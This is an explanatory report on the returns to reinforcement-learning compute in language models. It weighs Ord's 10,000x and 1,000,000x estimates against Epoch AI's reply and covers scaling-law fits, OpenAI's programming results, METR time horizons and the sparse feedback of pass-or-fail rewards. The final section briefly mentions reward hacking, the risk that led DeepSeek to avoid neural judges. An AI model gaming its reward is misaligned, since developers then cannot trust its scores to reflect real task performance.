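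| Compute | S-curve, ceiling 0.6 | S-curve, ceiling 1.0 | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 3.2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The second S-curve has B = 0.65 and C_mid = 6. Over the first tenfold range, the three curves differ by no more than 0.02, which benchmark noise could easily hide. At 100 units, they differ by up to 0.29. The slopes that analysts read from OpenAI's charts have the same limitation.

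Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both laws on the same runs. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, an open base model from Alibaba, and trained one copy on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and continued to step 350, which used nearly twice as much compute in total. Within the first 200 steps the two laws were hard to tell apart. Each explained between 84% and 99% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Converted to tenfold steps in chip-hours, the log-linear slopes are:

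| Benchmark | Maths training: points per tenfold step | Maths and code training: points per tenfold step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 21.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.5 | 12.9 |

After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The model trained on both began to level off, and the straight line overestimated its later scores on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench. Predictions worked well for mathematics and for the average of all five benchmarks, but were less reliable for coding and planning. So even with the same base model and mostly the same training problems, results from the first 200 steps were not enough to tell which law would hold for the next 150.

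The fitted ceilings were even less reliable. For the model trained on maths and code, fitting the S-curve to the same scores gives a LiveCodeBench ceiling of 48.5% when the horizontal axis is chip-hours and 38.0% when it is training steps. For the maths-only model, the fitted ceiling reached the maximum of 100%, with a C_mid of more than a million chip-hours. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading such values as real limits.

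They also offer a theoretical reason for the shapes. In their account, a model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and RL makes successful strategies more likely. They prove that both laws approximate the resulting growth under simplifying assumptions, including a single training problem. The proof covers only a limited range of compute, so it doesn't support long extrapolations.

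### Steps, compute and other tasks

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026), which announced a new model, reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks grow log-linearly with the number of RL steps, and that accuracy also rises on tasks outside the training set. The curves are self-reported, and they don't show the absolute amount of compute.

Measuring compute in training steps can make returns look better than they are. Rollouts usually get longer as a model learns to reason, so later steps use more compute. In the runs by Cheng and colleagues, performance rises 28 to 46% more per tenfold increase in steps than per tenfold increase in chip-hours. The size of the effect in Meta's run is unclear, because the company penalised long reasoning. On some benchmarks, the model's answers grew longer, then became much shorter, then grew again.

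Meta takes the growth in pass@16 as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing its range of solutions. But 16 attempts may be too few to detect narrowing. Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, their maths-and-code model beat its base model at up to 64 attempts but fell behind at 256. Its pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, while pass@1024 fell from 63.1% to 60.5%. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, both measures improved, with pass@1024 rising from 34% to 67%.

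Some of these differences at high attempt counts depend on only a few successes. On AIME 2024, the maths-only model solved 25 of 30 problems at least once and the base model solved 27. In 1,024 attempts, the base model solved one of the two extra problems three times and the other once. The researchers also sorted 16 answers per question by method. RL reduced the average number of different methods from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method missing from the base model's 16. This doesn't show that RL taught those methods, because the base model might also use them if it made more attempts.

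Gains on the training tasks did not reliably carry over to other work either. After RL on mathematics, Qwen's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 29.4% to 35.3%, but its score on ToolUse, which tests whether a model calls a tool in the required format, fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. In one failure, the model made the correct call, then made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the call. Adding coding problems to the training raised the CodeContests score from 23.6% to 30.2% but didn't fix the tool use. Google's Gemma model, trained on the same mathematics problems, did the opposite of Qwen, getting worse at CodeContests and better at ToolUse. Smooth improvement on mathematics is therefore a poor guide to performance in research engineering, which involves both code and tools.

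### Agentic coding, and the distance from frontier scale

Public scaling curves for agentic coding are scarce. Microsoft AI plots pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, during RL on coding and tool use. It says performance in its RL runs improves log-linearly over thousands of steps. The resulting model has 35 billion active parameters and solves 52.8% of SWE-bench Pro.

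This is useful evidence that models can keep improving during long RL runs on repository tasks, but it may not isolate the effect of compute. The report gives more detail about the company's run on science, mathematics and competition programming. When that run collapsed or a better base model became available, the team fine-tuned a base model on about a million of the earlier attempts and continued RL from there. The team also raised the maximum rollout length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. If the coding run went similarly, its curve reflects better base models, longer rollouts and improved software as well as more RL compute.

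Some environments may not follow a simple scaling law. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examines RL in Craftax, a survival game. Its fitted laws were accurate, but the best performance for each compute budget did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training. The paper concludes that there is no reason to expect scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments. A survival game is very different from software work, but coding environments also vary a lot in difficulty and in how they give rewards.

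All the controlled studies are small by the standards of leading developers. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 chip-hours and had 7,400 steps of 2,048 rollouts. If every rollout had used its full allowance of 14,000 tokens, the run would have taken 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual rule of 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The longest run by Cheng and colleagues took at most 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. RL with a tenth of the compute that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 70 times the larger of these figures. A cluster of 200,000 chips, like the one xAI used for Grok 4, uses 100,000 chip-hours in half an hour.

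In the longest extrapolation in either study, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to Scout's first 16,000 chip-hours and predicted its performance at 45,000, about three times as much compute. Nobody has published a test across a 70-fold increase in compute. A leading developer would also be unlikely to follow one curve over that range, because it can replace the base model or add harder tasks as the gains run out, and either change gives the next run a different ceiling.

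## How much capability has reinforcement-learning compute bought since 2024?

Leading developers have published very few curves of performance against RL compute. OpenAI published the best-known one with o1 in September 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this curve that RL compute has to grow about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute, the compute a trained model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. This is the most pessimistic estimate of how much RL compute improves performance, and Epoch AI thinks the data are too limited to support such a strong conclusion. OpenAI's programming results from the same period show large gains, but OpenAI probably changed more than the amount of RL from one model to the next.

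### The slopes in OpenAI's chart

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), contains two plots of the model's pass@1 on AIME, a mathematics competition. One shows the score against the compute OpenAI used for RL, and the other against the compute the model used to think before answering. The compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. In both plots, the points lie close to a straight line.

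Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a paper from November 2025, compared the two lines. Each covers about a hundredfold range of compute, or two tenfold steps. More inference compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%, which is 30 points per tenfold step. More RL compute raises it from about 33% to 66%, which is 16.5 points per step. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would therefore take:

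60 points / 16.5 points per step ≈ 3.636 steps

10^3.636 ≈ 4,300 times as much RL compute

Ord gets 10,000x because he treats the RL slope as half the inference slope. That makes it 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, so 60 points take exactly four such increases. A 1.5-point difference in the slope more than doubles the answer. Small errors in reading the chart have a similar effect. If the RL line ran from 31% to 68%, the answer would be about 1,750x, and if it ran from 35% to 64%, about 14,000x. The chart therefore supports "thousands of times" better than any particular number.

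The inference slope doesn't seem to be specific to o1. Ord finds about the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on practice AIME problems and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. He adds that for other combinations of model and benchmark, scores level off below 80% or have a different, often worse, slope.

The RL slope may be shallow partly because rollouts get longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. A model that gained 33 points from each tenfold increase in steps would then gain only 16.5 from each tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI's chart doesn't show rollout lengths, so it is unclear how much of the difference this explains. But developers can limit rollout length, so the slope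 may depend on choices OpenAI made for o1.

### Checks on o3 and GPT-5

Ord checked his estimate against the chart from the o3 launch, which uses a different version of AIME. The score rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in compute, or 15.5 points per increase. At that rate, a 60-point gain would take about 7,400 times as much compute, which is close to Ord's figure. This is better evidence than the o1 chart because it covers the whole 10,000-fold range and needs no extrapolation. However, the last increase also involves a change of model from o1 to o3, and OpenAI may have improved o3 in ways unrelated to the amount of RL.

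He also compared how many tokens the models need to reach the same score. If a tenfold increase in RL compute raises scores half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, it should have the same effect as using √10, or about 3.2, times as many tokens. OpenAI's charts show o3 matching o1's scores with about a third of the inference compute, as this rule predicts.

GPT-5 matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Ord says this would fit GPT-5 having ten times as much RL compute as o3. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's RL compute, so this can't confirm the rule. If the increase was only threefold, RL compute would have been worth as much as inference compute. Developers can also shorten a model's reasoning directly. Epoch AI points out, for example, that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less verbose between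 Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Ord could not run the same checks on other companies because they keep their training curves confidential. He argues that their models are about as good as OpenAI's, so none of them can be getting much better returns from RL. This is weak evidence because a company can also keep up through pretraining. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably under 5% of its pretraining compute at launch.

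### From 10,000x to 1,000,000x

Ord then asks how much RL it would take to match a jump between generations of GPT models. He calls the result an educated guess, and it rests on three figures:

- OpenAI increased pretraining compute about 100-fold at each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4.
- Increasing training compute 100-fold improves a model about as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. Ord takes this from a 2021 paper by Andy Jones on board games and a 2023 Epoch AI report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson.
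- RL needs twice as many tenfold steps as inference for the same gain, according to the o1 and o3 charts.

A 1,000-fold increase in inference compute is three tenfold steps, so RL needs six, or 1,000,000 times as much compute.

The estimate of 1,000,000x is much less certain than the 10,000x, because doubling the number of steps squares both the multiplier and any error in the borrowed figure. If the right figure for inference were 300x instead of 1,000x, the result would be 90,000x, and if it were 3,000x, the result would be 9,000,000x. Both borrowed estimates are also older than o1. Reasoning models may use extra inference compute better than the systems that Jones, Villalobos and Atkinson had in mind, in which case 1,000x is too high.

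Ord thinks the estimate fits with RL extracting little information from each FLOP. However, if that shortfall were a constant factor, it would only shift the line sideways on a logarithmic axis, without flattening it.

How much further developers can scale RL depends on how much RL compute they already use. Ord estimates that RL compute had grown about 1,000,000-fold by late 2025 while no more than doubling the total cost of training. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another increase of that size would multiply the whole training budget by roughly the same factor. Ord calculates that such an increase for Grok 4 would require xAI to replace every chip in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and that the training run would use five years of the world's electricity production.

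If the slope stays the same, that rules out a GPT-sized jump from RL alone. Even if 90,000x were the right figure, the run would be far too expensive. But at a slope of 15 points per step, a single tenfold increase in RL compute still makes a visible difference on a benchmark.

### Better answers and longer reasoning

RL can improve a model's answers without increasing the number of tokens it uses, which adds no cost after training. It can also train the model to make good use of much longer reasoning, but the extra tokens add to the cost of each run.

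Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate the two effects. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Anthropic's October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which many users call Sonnet 3.6, and assumed that the newer model was built from the older one. Using Epoch AI's data, he plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it used, on a logarithmic axis, and drew a straight line through them. The line estimates Sonnet 3.7's score at the number of tokens Sonnet 3.6 used. The gap between that score and Sonnet 3.6's actual score is the gain at a fixed length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

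| Benchmark | Gain at a fixed length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice AIME problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than ten times as many on GPQA Diamond. Ord estimates that RL raised the cost of training these early reasoning models by only about 1%, so nearly all of the extra cost came from using them.

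An earlier Epoch AI analysis of the same models, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, split the gains about equally. Ho and Berg credited RL with all of Sonnet 3.7's gains with thinking mode off. But they acknowledged that even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as Sonnet 3.6. Ord's method corrects for this difference.

Ord acknowledges that a straight line exaggerates the contrast on the practice AIME problems, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. When he used S-shaped curves instead, longer reasoning still accounted for most of the gain. If Anthropic also improved the model in other ways before the reasoning training, the true gain from RL at a fixed reasoning length would be even smaller.

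The percentages show where the costs arise, but they don't measure how much RL contributed to the gains. Ord writes that RL taught the model to use the longer reasoning productively. Without that training, letting Sonnet 3.6 write 30 times as much would probably not have added 28 points on MATH. All 34 points therefore count toward RL's effect on the model's abilities, though 28 of them come with a higher cost per answer, which users have to pay.

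None of the three benchmarks involves working in a code repository, where the distinction is harder to draw. An agent fixing a bug has to use tokens to read files, make edits and run tests, and Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often require more steps. It also says that RL lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute, including many of METR's tasks. For those tasks, the gain from RL can't be converted into an equivalent amount of inference compute.

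### When more RL pays for itself

More RL can be worth paying for despite poor returns if a model has many users. Ord writes that frontier developers already spend more on running their models than they spent on training them. If ten times as much RL lets a model reach the same score with a third of the tokens, it cuts the cost of running that model by two thirds. The table compares this saving with the extra training cost, both as multiples of the pretraining cost.

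| RL cost before the tenfold step | Extra training cost | Running cost at which the step pays for itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 9 | 13.5 |

The running cost is the total over the model's whole period of use, before the saving from that step. Taking the pretraining cost as 1, suppose a developer expects to spend 5 on running a model. The first step costs 0.09 and cuts the running cost from 5 to about 1.7. The second costs 0.9 and saves another 1.1, which is still a net gain. The third would cost 9 and save only about 0.4. On Ord's numbers, then, developers had a reason to keep increasing RL until it cost about as much as pretraining. Ord agrees that the early increases were a good deal, but he is pessimistic about increases beyond that point.

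The calculation counts token savings as the only benefit of RL. A developer might pay for the third step anyway if it let the model do work that no cheaper model could do.

### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI replied that Ord may be overstating how poorly RL scales and how burdensome inference costs are. It agrees that RL's gains come largely with longer reasoning, and that extra inference often looks more efficient than extra RL on tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer. It adds that Ord may even be underestimating the returns to inference, because he mostly ignores methods such as sampling many answers and choosing the best.

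Its first objection to the 10,000x figure is that the o1 chart has unlabelled axes and only a few data points, and that scaling trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. The missing labels are now less of a problem, because Ord found a 2025 version of the chart that gives relative amounts of compute and confirms that both plots cover a hundredfold range. The small number of data points is still a problem, since an error of a couple of percentage points at each end changes the answer by a factor of two or more.

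The more important objection is that better training methods can change the slope. Epoch AI cites a study of RL scaling laws in which an improved recipe gains more than twice as much as GRPO per tenfold increase in compute on comparable benchmarks. Doubling the slope in OpenAI's chart would give 33 points per tenfold increase. Going from 20% to 80% would then take about 66 times as much RL compute instead of 4,300 times, and RL would scale slightly better than inference. The figure in the comparison with pretraining would drop from 1,000,000x to about 1,000x.

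It is unclear whether OpenAI could make its curve this much steeper. Epoch AI says the study used far less compute than o1 or o3. The study's baseline was GRPO, and OpenAI may already have used a better recipe for o1, though it has not said how it trained the model. A steeper curve may also level off sooner. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, most changes to the recipe altered how quickly the model approached its performance ceiling but barely changed the ceiling.

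Epoch AI also suggests that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently for o1 and o3, when RL was a small part of the training cost. It expects that developers have since improved the slope, largely through better and more varied tasks. Developers have also extended RL beyond mathematics and code, where a curve for a mathematics test can't show the gains. These are reasonable guesses, but Epoch AI reports no measurement of the slope for any later frontier model.

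Its argument about inference costs is better supported by data. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Costs fall because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, software and chips improve, and models learn to reason in fewer words.

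At those rates, it takes 18 to 25 months to cancel out a 30-fold increase in tokens. A company can wait to get last year's capability at a low price, but one that wants to automate AI research as early as possible will be using the newest models on the hardest tasks it can give them, so it will pay close to the full price. Epoch AI and Ord can both be right, because Epoch AI compares the cost of a fixed capability over time, while Ord is mainly concerned with the cost of each new one.

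The fall in costs may also slow. Epoch AI warns that models below a certain size may be unable to work well as agents, however developers train them. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle, and benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

### Ord's later estimates

Ord has slightly raised his forecast of how much cheap growth is left. In his October 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, from ten times as much RL. In the paper that followed a month later, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much.

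Ord gave his reasons for the higher figure in replies to readers in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He argued that RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and then about tenfold again, since GPT-4.5 showed that OpenAI could afford a training run ten times as large. By his rule, the two steps together would improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, or by about 30 points on a test like AIME in the steep part of the curve. He expected only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing" from 2027.

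He also said that growth in compute had driven much of AI progress since 2020 and would probably matter about half as much in future. He expects companies to keep increasing pretraining, RL and inference together, but says a new method might take over from all three.

On 16 February, the day Epoch AI published its reply, Ord posted his last answers in the thread, which do not address the argument about better recipes. He adds that RL has another limit, because it helps only with tasks that have verifiable rewards and that companies care enough about to train on heavily. He concludes that benchmarks now overstate progress on other tasks. This applies less to research engineering than to most work, because tests and timings can score much of it and AI companies want it for their own use.

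### Programming results from GPT-4o to o3

AIME scores are weak evidence of engineering ability, so OpenAI's scores on programming tasks are more useful here. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, with three reasoning models on problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests and rates competitors.

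| Model | Codeforces rating | Percentile of human competitors | SWE-bench Verified, gain over the model above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11 | |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62 | 8.1 points |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89 | 8.6 points |
| o3 (early version) | 2,724 | 99.8 | 22.8 points |

The paper attributes o1's gain over o1-preview on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, to additional RL compute. For o3, it says only that OpenAI used much more compute than for o1. If that means the tenfold increase in RL compute shown in the launch chart, and nothing else changed, then that increase raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 22.8 points, compared with 16.5 points per tenfold increase on AIME. The 22.8-point figure probably overstates the effect of compute alone, because new training tasks and better tool use would also raise the score.

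The gains were smaller on HackerRank Astra, whose 65 tasks are more ordinary development work that involves building features across several files. o1-preview beat GPT-4o by about 10 points on pass@1, and o1 added only 3 more, reaching 63.9%, although the same training raised o1's Codeforces rating by 415 points.

OpenAI isolated the effect of RL more carefully in o1-ioi, a model it prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students. It started with the finished o1 and continued RL on difficult programming problems, which raised the model's Codeforces rating from 1,673 to 1,807. Generating many solutions and rejecting those that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2,092, and a more elaborate, hand-designed selection method raised it to 2,214. The extra RL therefore added 134 points, and the extra inference compute added 407.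 This fits Ord's view that inference is the easier way to raise a score, although OpenAI doesn't say how much compute the extra RL took.

o3 then reached 2,724 without any of the hand-designed selection. The olympiad results show the same change. With the permitted 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points, and it needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions chosen from about 1,000 attempts per problem. In some cases it wrote a slow but simple program and used it to check the output of its faster one. OpenAI says that this kind of checking emerged during RL and made the hand-designed methods unnecessary.

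The model could now carry out by itself, in a single attempt, a method that once took engineering effort and thousands of samples. The slope of one model's chart doesn't measure this kind of gain. But OpenAI tested a later version of o3 on the olympiad problems than on Codeforces, and that version had newer training data, so the improvement can't be credited to RL compute alone.

### Time horizons and the shared base model

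METR's time horizons are a closer measure of research engineering, since the tasks come from software and research work and include RE-Bench. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated several models' horizons after expanding the test suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Older suite | Newer suite |
| --- | --- | --- |
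| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18) | 5 (3–10) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |

METR's article gives no horizon for o1. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR had to modify its agent software slightly to test o1, so a figure for o1 would not be strictly comparable.

From GPT-4o to o3, the horizon grew about tenfold on the older suite and 24-fold on the newer one. From o3 to GPT-5, it grew by a factor of 1.5 or 1.8, and the intervals overlap. The first increase is far too large to be an artefact of the tests, but the second is uncertain. Changing only the software that runs the tests lowered o3's horizon on the older tasks from 94 minutes to 78. The measurements are also weak for very long tasks, because METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

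Calculating the return on RL compute from these horizons would require knowing how much each model received. If GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, as Ord supposes, then a tenfold increase multiplied the horizon by about 1.8 on the newer suite. If it had only three times as much, a tenfold increase would have multiplied the horizon by about 3.3. The horizons also reflect longer reasoning. In the discussion thread, Ord says he would not be surprised if horizons kept rising partly because of higher inference spending, which might not show up in a benchmark that ignores cost.

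The series would still be valuable evidence if all the models had the same base model. Two industry analysts, Kourabi and Patel, claim without citing a source that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, and that post-training and RL alone drove 18 months of gains. This is plausible, and Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 is compatible with it, but the estimate doesn't identify the base model. OpenAI's o1 announcement and *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* both compare o1 with GPT-4o without calling GPT-4o its base.

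Their article also gives a reason to doubt the word "alone". It explains that OpenAI's models gain knowledge of more recent events through continued pretraining of an existing model. Meta used a trillion tokens for this stage in a recent code model, and Kourabi and Patel expect OpenAI to use five to ten trillion. That would be 15 to 30% of the number DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro from scratch. So two models descended from GPT-4o may have had very different amounts of next-token training.

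If the claim is right, OpenAI went from a horizon of about 5 minutes to more than 3 hours without pretraining a new model from scratch. This would be strong evidence that that much progress on software and research tasks did not require a larger pretraining run. It would not show how much of the progress came from RL compute, because continued pretraining, fine-tuning, better environments and longer reasoning could all have contributed. It also would not show that the same RL would have worked on a weaker base model.

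These contributions would be difficult to separate even with OpenAI's records. Kourabi and Patel report that developers add rollouts from earlier RL runs to the data for continued pretraining. Some of what a model learns from next-token prediction therefore comes from RL compute used to train its predecessor.

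## Why is reinforcement learning on long engineering tasks expensive?

Research-engineering tasks can take a skilled person hours, and a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens on one before a test can score its work. The compute per attempt rises with the number of tokens, but each attempt still ends in a single reward. Each training step also takes longer, and suitable tasks are harder to build and to score reliably.

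### At most one bit per rollout

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord compares how much a model can learn from pretraining and from RL, measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. This comparison is separate from Ord's estimates based on OpenAI's benchmark charts.

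A model with no idea which of 100,000 tokens came next would gain about 17 bits of information from seeing the right one (log₂ 100,000). A partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so it gains less. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. As a check, he divides the number of bits GPT-4 could store, about 3 × 10¹³ assuming it has a trillion parameters, by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens. This also gives 3 bits per token, but it shows only that the model had room for that much information, not that it learned that much.

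A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information per rollout, no matter how long it is. The last column below uses the usual counts of 6 FLOP per parameter per token for pretraining and 8 for RL.

| Rollout length in tokens | Bits from pretraining on as many tokens | Most bits from the reward | Pretraining's advantage per FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 | 40,000x |
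| 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 | 400,000x |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1 | 4,000,000x |

Ord takes 10,000 tokens as typical of models like o1 and guesses one million for the tasks on which METR tested o3. METR allowed about 16 million tokens per task, but that limit included text the model read.

A whole training run also gives the model little information. *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, counts 5.3 million rollouts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Those rollouts gave the model at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. The run took 101,000 chip-hours, so it yielded an average of at most about 52 bits per chip-hour.

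Rollouts have been getting longer. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, an article by Mechanize, which sells RL environments, puts the average at about 20,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified and about 100,000 on the newest RL tasks when Grok 4 was current. It also cites an Epoch AI finding that transcripts grow about fivefold a year. If rewards stay pass-or-fail, the information per token falls by the same factor each year.

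A reward gives a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model nearly always fails, one more failure is no surprise, and the informative successes are rare. For a success rate p, the average information in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table also gives the chance that all 8 rollouts in a group get the same reward, in which case GRPO gets no training signal from them. That chance is the same at a 75% success rate as at 25%, at 90% as at 10%, and at 99% as at 1%.

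| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Chance that 8 rollouts all get the same reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |

Even on short tasks, a large share of rollouts can be wasted. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, in which 83% of rollouts failed and 74% of groups gave no learning signal. If every problem had the same 17% success rate, all the rollouts in a group of 8 would fail only 23% of the time. So unless the groups were very small, the problems varied widely in difficulty, and most rollouts went to problems that were much too hard or too easy.

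### Is a bit about success worth more?

Ord acknowledges that his count is weak in treating all bits alike. Success or failure is always relevant to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of very little use. His figures are also upper limits, since a model may not learn everything its training data offer.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, develops this into a full reply. It argues that most pretraining updates help the model predict incidental words and are noise for a particular task. RL gives far fewer bits, but they all concern the task. In support, the post says that RL often produces strong gains within ten steps, and that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well than RL, even though fine-tuning gives a signal at every token. The post gives no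 data for either claim. Fine-tuning only on successes also discards the information in the failures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of each bit.

Better evidence comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers froze a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes, or 208 bits), which adjust the model's weights through fixed random matrices. RL on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school mathematics problems, raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached only 83%, and in general it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. The researchers suggest that over repeated attempts, the features that matter correlate with the reward while the rest cancel out. A worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter.

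This experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much the model learns per rollout. With 4 rollouts per problem and three passes through the data, the model made 90,000 rollouts. The trained parameters can hold at most 208 bits, so the model stored no more than about 0.002 bits per rollout, far below the theoretical limit of one bit. If so few bits can improve a score this much, the number of bits stored is a poor guide to the gain in performance.

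However, 208 bits are far too few to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They also list a second starting score of 88.2%, from another study. Against that baseline, training 13 parameters adds less than 4 points. The result is more convincing across six mathematics benchmarks, where training 196 parameters achieved 87% of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

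No comparable measurement seems to exist for long coding tasks, where the reply has to account for a much larger gap in information per FLOP. For RL to match pretraining, one bit about whether a rollout succeeded would have to be worth 40,000 pretraining bits if the rollout is 10,000 tokens long, and 4 million if it is a million tokens long. The blog post accepts that RL is short of information and works only when the base model is already close to the desired behaviour. Its argument explains why RL on a strong base model can be efficient, but it doesn't remove the penalty for longer rollouts.

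### Which of the hundreds of steps mattered?

Credit assignment means working out which actions in a rollout led to its result. GRPO does very little of this, because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the announcement of a coding model, describes a typical failure. The model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward, so RL does little to discourage it.

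A mistake that only slightly lowers the success rate takes many rollouts to detect. Suppose a model succeeds in 50% of rollouts without the mistake and 48% of those with it. A researcher would need about 5,000 rollouts of each kind for this difference to be twice its standard error. At 100,000 tokens per rollout, that is a billion tokens in total. If the mistake instead halved the success rate to 25%, about 28 rollouts of each kind would meet the same threshold. RL doesn't run this test explicitly, but its updates have to average out the same noise. It therefore corrects slightly harmful habits much more slowly than disastrous ones.

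### Methods that give more feedback

The simplest remedy is partial credit, such as a reward for the share of tests that pass. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for a model with 0.8 billion parameters that answers questions using a search tool. One reward required an exact match with the reference answer, and the other two also gave credit for overlapping words. The exact-match reward produced the worst results with every random seed, even when the results were scored by exact match. The experiment used one very small model on short tasks, but it shows that partial credit can work better in training even when only a fully correct answer counts. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very finely graded score.

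Developers can also score individual steps. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes process reward models, separate networks that judge each reasoning step. DeepSeek avoided neural judges for R1's reasoning tasks because of the risk of reward hacking, and process reward models carry the same risk. Another method, GRPO-VPS, needs no separate judge. It divides a rollout into segments, checks after each one how likely the model is to give the correct answer, and gives more credit to segments that raise this probability. This works well when a problem has one known answer. In a code repository, many different changes may fix the same bug, so the correct answer is harder to define.

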